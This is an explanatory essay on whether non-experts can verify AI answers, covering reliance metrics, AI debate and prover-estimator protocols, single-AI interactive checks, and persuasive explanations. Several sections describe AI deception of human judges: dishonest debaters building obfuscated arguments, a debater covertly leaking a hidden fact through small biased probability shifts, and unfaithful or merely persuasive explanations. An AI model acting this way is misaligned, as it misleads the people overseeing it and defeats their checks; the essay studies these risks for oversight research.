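# Can people verify AI answers they cannot check themselves?

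## What it takes to verify an answer you cannot work out yourself

People now ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, such as what a blood test means, whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, or how to write a program. The system usually gives reasons with its answer, and someone has to decide whether to accept the answer. That person is the judge, or a lay judge if they have no expertise in the subject. Researchers disagree about how well such a judge can do this. Some think structured help, like a second AI arguing the opposite case, lets a judge check answers they could not work out themselves. Others think AI explanations mostly persuade people without informing them. A third group thinks the judge should rely on how well the system has performed in tests instead of assessing each answer.

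*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with a background in educational management and none in software who wanted an app for organising school trips. She wrote a specification, Google's AI Studio produced the program, and she tested it and worked through its bugs. Programmers call this vibe coding, which means describing a program in everyday language and judging the result mainly by running it. The case study presents the outcome as a success but notes that the tool still makes significant mistakes. A program can run without being correct. If the app had stored the pupils' medical details where any visitor could read them, every button would still have worked, and someone who has never heard of that kind of fault has no reason to look for it.

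Code is also relatively easy to verify. *Vibe coding* (2025) points out that a user can run a program or test it automatically, but may have to read an AI-written text line by line. Warning users about the risks does not help much. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that non-coders, novices and professionals all recognised the risks of AI-written code, but their ability to evaluate and debug it still depended on experience.

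### Why a person cannot check

A person can be unable to check an answer because of an information gap, a skill gap or too little time. In an information gap, the judge lacks facts that the AI has, as when the AI has read a 300-page case file and the judge has not. In a skill gap, the judge has all the material but cannot assess it. The maker of the school-trips app could have opened every file of her program and still been unable to assess the code. A professional programmer with ten minutes before a release has the code and the skill to review it, but a proper review would take an afternoon.

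People who lack information need different help from people who lack skill. Quoting the relevant page of a case file may be enough for someone who has not seen the file. Quoting the relevant line of code does not help a non-programmer, though it might be all a hurried professional needs. Experimenters therefore have to choose which gap to build into a test. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used both kinds. In some tasks the AI systems saw an article that the judge did not, and in others everyone saw the same material but the judge was the weaker reasoner. Hiding a text lets the experimenter control exactly what the judge is missing, but it is a poor stand-in for a system that reasons far better than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this point and recommends that the gap between judge and AI span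 several abilities, with missing information as only one part of it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a related list, drawn from research on people who supervise automated systems. To spot an error, an overseer must have evidence of it available, notice that evidence, and interpret it correctly. Too little time makes the evidence harder to notice. Lack of knowledge can make it harder both to notice and to interpret, which is one reason skill gaps are so hard to fix from outside.

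Time is the easiest of these obstacles to quantify. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. Let κ be the average number of minutes needed to find a fault that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes somebody loses later if it is missed. Checking saves time only when the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − R). If a fault takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to clean up after when missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. For someone who needs an hour to find the fault, the threshold rises to about 10%. Checking drafts that are wrong 5% of the time would then take this person more time than it saves, even though a missed fault still takes 600 minutes to clean up. The formula treats a lack of skill as extra search time and assumes that a long enough search always finds the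 fault. That is optimistic, because a non-programmer looking for a security hole may never find it.

In the model presented in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead rational workers to sharply different habits. Some of the weaker verifiers delegate too much and check less, even without any bias or laziness.

### Trust, reliance and verification

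Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's answer and acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, separates the two because either can occur without the other. For example, a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and it is also a behaviour, whatever the person feels about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security holes.

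To verify an answer is to try to establish whether it is correct from evidence about the answer itself. Justified trust is broader, because it means accepting an answer on any evidence that makes it likely to be correct, including evidence about the source. Someone who takes a pharmacist's word about a dose has not verified it, but may have excellent grounds for trust in the pharmacist's training and record. People with justified trust will still sometimes accept a wrong answer. A person who accepts an answer because it sounds confident does not have justified trust, even if the answer happens to be right.

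Higher trust is therefore not in itself a success. Suppose a redesigned interface raises people's acceptance of right answers from 70% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 70%. A survey would probably record more trust, but users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether the change does good or harm depends on how often the AI is right, which a trust questionnaire does not measure. Raees and Papangelis note that counting how often people agree with the AI has the same defect, because agreeing with a wrong answer raises the count as much as agreeing with a right one.

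### How researchers measure judging

To measure judgment properly, an experimenter needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Let *a* be the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, also called the false acceptance rate. Discrimination is the difference, *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, whether by flipping a coin or by accepting everything.

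Two rates are needed because a judge can go wrong in two ways. A judge may be poor at telling good advice from bad, or may lean towards accepting or rejecting advice regardless of its quality. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick a signal out of noise. The redesigned interface above changed judges' general leaning but not their ability to tell good advice from bad.

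Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, depends on both of these and on how often the AI is right. A judge who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time scores 95% accuracy, but has a false acceptance rate of 100% and does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. A judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so the judge's discrimination is 0.2, which is weak but better than chance. The judge reviews 1,000 answers from an AI that is right half the time, then 1,000 from an AI that is right 95% of the time.

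| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 350 of 500 | 665 of 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 250 of 500 | 25 of 50 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 58% | 96% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 38% | 92% |
| Judge's accuracy | 60% | 69% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 50% | 95% |

The judge is useful with the poorer AI. An answer has a 50% chance of being right before the verdict, 58% if the judge accepts it and 38% if the judge rejects it. With the better AI, the judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, although the judge has learned nothing, and the verdicts are no longer useful. An answer that this judge rejects is still right about 92% of the time, so unless a mistaken acceptance is much worse than a mistaken rejection, it makes sense to use the answer whether the judge accepts or rejects it.

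### When a judge beats deference

Accepting whatever the AI says is called deference, and any form of human checking has to beat it to be worth the trouble. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Deference is then correct with probability *p*. The judge's verdict is correct when the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, which happens with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). The judge does better than deference if

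*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*.

Subtracting *pa* from both sides gives

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*(1 − *a*).

On the left are the wrong answers the judge catches, and on the right are the right answers the judge throws away. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) turns this into a condition on the odds that the AI is right:

*p*/(1 − *p*) < (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).

For the invented judge, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.3, or five to three, so checking beats deference only if the AI is right less than 62.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, rejecting every answer beats checking if the odds that the AI is right are below *b*/*a*, which for this judge means the AI is right less than about 42% of the time. The judge's verdicts are therefore useful only when the AI is right between about 42% and 62.5% of the time.

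More discrimination widens that range, but the judge's leaning determines where it lies. A weak judge should therefore rarely object to a good AI's answers. A judge who rejects just 1% of right answers and catches 20% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.19, slightly lower than the previous judge's, but is twenty times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This judge beats deference for any AI that is right less than about 95.2% of the time, and the floor of the range is about 45%.

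All this assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad, which they often are not. Mistakenly rejecting a program may only mean asking for another draft, while mistakenly accepting one could lead to children's medical records being published. If a mistaken acceptance is *k* times as bad as a mistaken rejection, the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by *k*. For the original judge to be worth consulting on an AI that is right 95% of the time, *k* would have to be above 11.4, as it surely is in some uses of AI.

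Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar baseline, which is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the human's own answer. For someone who cannot work the answer out, the better policy is usually to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues also object to treating every accepted error as bad judgment, because a person who always follows a very reliable system will accept all its mistakes but may have had no better policy. So they split the loss into two parts. One comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and more scepticism can reduce only this part. The other comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to.

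The same arithmetic affects how to read experiments. In consultancy, a common comparison condition, one AI argues for a single answer, and the experimenter usually assigns it the wrong answer half the time. This provides plenty of errors to study, but it also makes deference look bad, because deferring is right only half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, wanted something closer to ordinary use, so they told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A method can beat deference in the first setting and lose to it in the second, even if judges are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both.

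In the formula, *a* and *b* may change as AI improves. People who know that a system is usually right may accept more of what it says. The errors that remain may also be the hardest to see. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this because, they argue, the output of more capable systems looks more convincing even when it is wrong.

### Why AI developers depend on human judgments

Like chatbot users, the people who rate answers during a language model's training can be weak judges. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, people choose the better of two outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. This training rewards correct answers only to the extent that raters can recognise them. If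 raters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the model learns to sound confident.

Where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that has tests, developers can reward the AI based on that check. But someone still has to decide whether the tests cover what the user needed, and there may be no test for a legal opinion or a research plan. Recchia and colleagues describe a potential "dependency trap", in which people most want AI in areas where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

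Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers test these methods with an arrangement called sandwiching, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes as having three parties: a non-expert human, an AI that can do the task but may not share the human's aims, and an expert human. The non-expert judges the AI's answers with whatever help the method provides, and researchers check those judgments against the expert's answers. This works only on questions that some expert can already answer. Applying the results to systems that outperform every expert is an extrapolation, with no expert answers to check it against.

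## The case that a weak judge can check a strong answer with structured help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To split 8,051 into two smaller factors by hand, most people would have to try one divisor after another. But anyone told that the factors are 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute and be certain. It doesn't matter who proposed the factors or why, because wrong ones would give a different product.

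Nothing comparable exists for a long research plan. Suppose an AI proposes a ten-year programme to develop a new kind of battery. A reader can follow every sentence and still miss that the third year depends on a material that breaks down in heat. Reading the plan takes less work than writing it, but reading is not enough to check it. The only complete test is to carry out the plan, which takes ten years.

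Supporters of structured help think the right procedure can make questions about such plans more like questions about factors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) begin by sorting tasks by how much help the judge needs. For easy tasks, a person can do the job and the AI only has to copy it. For harder ones, the person cannot do the job but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. For harder tasks still, the answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, though they may understand a flaw once somebody points it out. The critic may also be wrong, so the criticism needs a reply, and that reply needs another, until the exchange becomes a debate.

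### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the basic version, the two AI systems give their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, the first AI, proposes Alaska. Bob, the second, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

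A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would branch into climate, cost and flights, and each of these would branch again. The judge sees only one path through these branches. That path is informative because each side picks the point it expects the other to have the most trouble answering. A debater who abandons an answer loses, so Alice cannot switch to Hawaii once Bali has beaten Alaska.

A counting game, also from Irving and colleagues, shows the procedure through to its last step. In a version with small numbers, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob must say which half's count is wrong. They then do the same with the disputed half.

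| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 57 |

The dispute has narrowed to whether 57 is prime. The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge never had to count the primes, only to check that Alice's two numbers added up to her previous one in each round and to test one number at the end. If Alice had counted honestly, the last number would have proved her right whichever halves Bob disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

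*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate closer to everyday work. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. A person can look up the installed version without understanding the program, and the maker of the school-trips app could probably have done so.

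Debate is mainly a proposal for training AI. Human judges would reward the winner during training, in the hope that the system learns to give answers that survive attack. Irving and colleagues point out that the trained system can then answer without a debate. A user who accepts such an answer is relying on the training. To verify the answer, the user would have to run a debate and judge it.

### What the complexity result proves

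The mathematical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a quick procedure H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, H can answer only easy questions. If one AI may supply a piece of evidence *x*, such as a pair of factors, H can also settle questions where the answer is yes exactly when some *x* passes its check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. If a second AI may reply with *y*, the condition for a yes becomes

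∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that some statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again as a fixed power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. In plain words, a quick judge who watches two perfect debaters can get the right answer to questions that the judge could never work out alone.

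The result depends on severe conditions: the judge never makes a mistake in applying H, the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and the question has a definite answer that the judge's final check settles. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and expect no real system to reach all of PSPACE. They also found a gap in it. Debaters can check a long simulation by halving the disputed stretch of time, much as Alice and Bob halved the range of numbers. But if the simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose random events that are each plausible but together almost impossible, so no single step looks wrong.

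The need for a definite answer excludes many of the questions people ask. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that tests of debate had used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut. A debate could settle whether the battery material breaks down in heat, but whether the programme deserves ten years of funding depends partly on what people value.

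### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

With human judges and real AI systems, the case for debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a whole story fit the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. In their example, two players argue over whether a photograph that the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. It shows a cat, and Alice mentions its green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. Each player can reveal one pixel, which settles the dispute if it gets that far. Irving and his two colleagues tried the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once players knew how to play.

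The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used no people. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. Then two AI players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% when it didn't. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% at random, 85.2% with commitment and 59.7% without. The honest player's advantage therefore depended heavily on making the liar commit. It also depended on what the honest player could show. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank space that ruled out an 8, and many of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s.

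The experiment used pixels, which cannot be false as sentences can, so it left out much of what makes human debates hard to judge. Irving and colleagues list several such problems. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A judge may understand every step of a long debate and still lose track of the overall argument. Training an AI to convince people could also teach it to deceive them if the opponent fails to expose the deception. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that only experiments with people could resolve such doubts. Researchers have since run some, with mixed results.

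### Flaws that neither side can find

In an early set of trials, reported in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates with people as both debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit them. Cross-examination, for example, could catch a debater who used an ambiguous word and picked its meaning later. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, and better judges would not solve the problem either. In these cases, a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

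For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true one. Alice then divides that interval into ten, and Bob still does not know which claim to dispute. In the game with the primes up to 64, Bob always knew which half to dispute because he could count the primes himself. The complexity result assumes unlimited computing power, which gives him that ability for every problem.

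A judge who ran the fast test would see that Alice is wrong here, but most arguments have no such test. The judge also cannot side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since Bob could say that about a sound argument too.

One response is to give up the narrowing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed a form of debate that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to a bad step, and the human judge examines only a small part of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this work on limiting what the judge has to inspect. The drawback is the length of the written argument. For a computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate,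 Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument written out so that people can judge it may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also narrow the dispute to smaller claims, but they change Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge the last one directly. Each round also includes a check that Bob's new estimates agree with his earlier ones. Alice scores only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more when the error is larger.

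Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she will be right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscation no longer helps her, even though Bob never found the flaw.

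The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can beat any estimator if she can split her claim into subclaims she can answer and the split is *stable*. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits her average gains without using much more computing than she does, whether or not her argument is stable. However, the estimator's computing grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the guarantee is practical only if the prover splits her claims into a few subclaims at a time.

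A split is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. About a sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A ten-step proof in which every step must hold has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% doubts can add up to 10%.

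The number of debates needed before training can distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take on the order of 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if it is 10. Splitting a proof into ten parts in each of five rounds also produces 100,000 steps, so when ρ is 10, debate would do no better than checking steps at random. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest.

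The protocol guards against accepting wrong answers, but it also rejects some right ones. If an honest prover knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses, because the judge cannot distinguish her from a prover who is hiding a flaw. This would be a problem for the battery programme if it depends on every stage succeeding. A case built on many independent studies would be less affected.

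The guarantee also holds only on average. Honest answers do better over many debates, so training should favour them, but the verdict on any single question may be wrong. The guarantee assumes that the human judgment in the last round is correct, so an error that most people share would go uncorrected. A July 2026 revision of the paper replaced the definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave trials with language models to later work.

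### Choosing which true things to say

Even a debater who is right and honest has some freedom in what to tell the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice proves it, but she selects the evidence of danger that points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew, though nobody argued that point and Alice's opponent, Bob, had no reason to contest it.

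Their theorems cover only the 2023 protocol applied to a computation that involves chance. In each round, Alice states a probability for the next step, and Bob can object if she is wrong. Both estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice uses that tolerance to convey a hidden fact by shifting each probability she states up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the fact. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to small errors, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the reference value. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until little about the hidden fact is left to reveal. This holds if the steps have probabilities between 1% and 99% and the hidden fact is not already obvious.

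The leak is slow. If the sensitivity measure is 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open. That is far longer than any conversation, but perhaps not longer than the computations this theory is meant for. Holland and colleagues also don't prove that the judge ends up believing anything false. In the bridge example, the maintenance may really have been neglected. The danger of misleading framing prompted their work, but their mathematics measures only how much the debate reveals about the hidden fact.

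As a partial remedy, they also let Bob object when Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over many rounds. A debater who shifts her figures enough for the check to detect then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest one still wins at least three times in five. To catch shifts below 1/(16*d*), the check must cover more than 256 rounds, which gives the judge more to examine. The remedy works against this way of leaking information, but it does not stop Alice from choosing her evidence about the bridge.

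### When questioning a single AI counts as verification

Most people consult one AI, without a second AI to argue against it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-AI protocols for the kind of computation that doubly-efficient debate covers, but the checker is an algorithm that follows its instructions perfectly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make the checker a person and allow for that person's mistakes.

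On their account, an AI's reply counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing the check, whatever the AI says. They use the example of a conference schedule that an AI claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and draws one at random. The AI has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random draw has at least a 1% chance of picking a broken one. Asking the AI to explain its choices may help the organiser decide where to look, but the explanation does not count as evidence.

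Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and passes *n* checks with probability at most

[1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ.

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once this figure falls to a chosen limit. The main theorem is that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most that limit, even if the AI adapts its replies to the questions. A second theorem is that a true claim survives *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ if the AI replies adequately with probability at least *a* each time. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but also make a true one more likely to fail by accident.

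With 100 requirements in the conference schedule, an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, and a limit of 5%, the formula requires 332 passed checks. The guarantee for a correct schedule then falls to almost zero, because every check multiplies it by 0.9 or less. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice. That takes 200 checks, and if the risk of a mistake is still 10% on the second reading, the organiser has at most a 1% chance of missing a conflict both times.

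Random checks are much more useful when one check can expose an error anywhere in the answer. For example, a person can check a claimed product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, without redoing the multiplication. They multiply each side of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would keep false acceptance below 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Their bound on false acceptance is 6.2% for someone who spends the same total effort redoing the whole multiplication. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as the researchers assume, it would also keep false acceptance to 5% or less.

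Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but they tested no people and left out the random checks that their theorems require. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, for a discrimination of 0.52. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did worse than chance, with Haiku accepting 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

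## The case that explanations persuade without informing

Everything in the previous section depends on a check that a person can carry out, such as dividing 57 by 3. Most AI explanations come with no such check. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, it will answer with several fluent paragraphs of reasons. A tenant who could not have answered the question usually cannot assess the reasons either. Sceptics think the paragraphs make the tenant more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

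Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to either solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. But if the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to its choice, Fok and Weld expect the drawing to be of little use, because it doesn't show how far away the other two exits are.

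Fok and Weld compared the claim with 29 published results, asking whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the pair did better in all five. In the 24 where the explanation did not let people check, the pair did no better in 21. It did better in the other three, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence score. This fits the claim, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable when the results were already public. Most of the 24 also involved older systems that highlighted influential words or factors, and only three gave reasons written out in sentences.

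### Why it depends on the reader

The drawn route works because everybody knows that a path cannot go through a wall. Fok and Weld connect this to research on group problem solving. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos found that a group member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others only under certain conditions, including that the others know enough to recognise a right solution. A more honest or skilled explainer cannot guarantee that the others know enough.

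In the school-trips app example, the AI might explain that the pupils' medical details are safe because the page that displays them requires a password. A web developer would check whether the database behind that page also blocks unauthorized access. The app's maker would find the same explanation reassuring, but it would give her nothing to verify, so whether an explanation is verifiable depends on who is reading it.

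Even an inaccurate AI is useful when readers can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 categories, but whose explanations always let readers tell whether it is right. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55% by accepting the AI's correct answers and classifying the remaining images themselves. Someone who could not classify any of the images would get only 10% right, but would know which ones and could take the rest to an expert.

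### What a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose a system can write a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A reader thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, then reads a convincing explanation for it. Out of 200 such answers, 100 would be right and 90 of those would have convincing explanations, as would 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The explanation should therefore raise the reader's estimate from 50% to only about 53%, or 90 out of 170.

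Now suppose the reader can check one step of the explanation, and that 90% of right explanations and 30% of wrong ones pass. A pass raises the same 50% belief to 90 out of 120, or 75%. In general, the reader multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

(share of right answers showing the sign) / (share of wrong answers showing it).

| What the reader observes | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 95% |
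|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is convincing | 9/8 | 53% | 96% |
| The explanation is not convincing | 1/2 | 33% | 90% |
| The checked step passes | 3 | 75% | 98% |
| The checked step fails | 1/7 | 12.5% | 73% |

It would take ten convincing explanations, each of them independent evidence, to raise the reader's confidence more than one passed check would. Explanations of the same answer from the same chatbot are far from independent.

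An unconvincing explanation is more informative than a convincing one, since it lowers a reader's confidence that the answer is right from 50% to 33%. But better writing removes that information. If the system gave convincing explanations for 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, readers would find its explanations more persuasive than before but learn nothing from them about which answers were right.

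The check has limits too. By the rule for beating deference, a reader who accepts only convincing answers does better than one who accepts every answer only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. For a reader who accepts only answers that pass the check, that limit is 87.5%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a failed check raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 5% to 27%, which may be reason enough to ask a lawyer about the lease.

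These rates are invented, and the argument depends on the two rates for convincing explanations being close together. One reason to expect this is that a language model can produce a detailed, fluent explanation for almost any answer. Such an explanation from a person has traditionally been some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to produce without any. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, call language models' explanations "persuasive but not informative". In their own user study, however, people who saw the AI's reasoning told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw no explanation.

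### Plausible, faithful and correct explanations

An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it believable. It is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes this definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is correct if what it claims is true and supports the answer. It can have any of these properties without the others.

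Suppose an AI answers that 2,047 is prime. It explains that 2,047 is 2¹¹ − 1, that 11 is prime, and that raising 2 to a prime power and subtracting 1 always gives a prime. If the model did get its answer this way, the explanation is faithful. It is also plausible, especially to a careful reader who tests the rule on 2, 3, 5 and 7 and gets 3, 7, 31 and 127, all prime. But the rule fails at 11, since 2,047 is 23 × 89. A reader who doesn't know that can come away with an accurate account of the AI's reasoning and a false belief about the number.

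Another AI might reproduce from its training data that 2,047 is not prime, then add the factors as a justification. That explanation is unfaithful, because the model never used the factors to reach its answer. But anyone can check the explanation by multiplying 23 by 89. This is why Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They point out that people also often answer by intuition and work out their reasons later, and those reasons can still be good.

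Text highlights can fail the same way. In another of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. That praise may well have led to its answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that.

### When stated reasoning leaves out what mattered

Faithfulness does matter to a reader who treats the explanation as a record of how the AI reached its answer. If a patient suggests a diagnosis and the AI agrees, the patient will want to know whether it weighed the symptoms or just repeated the suggestion.

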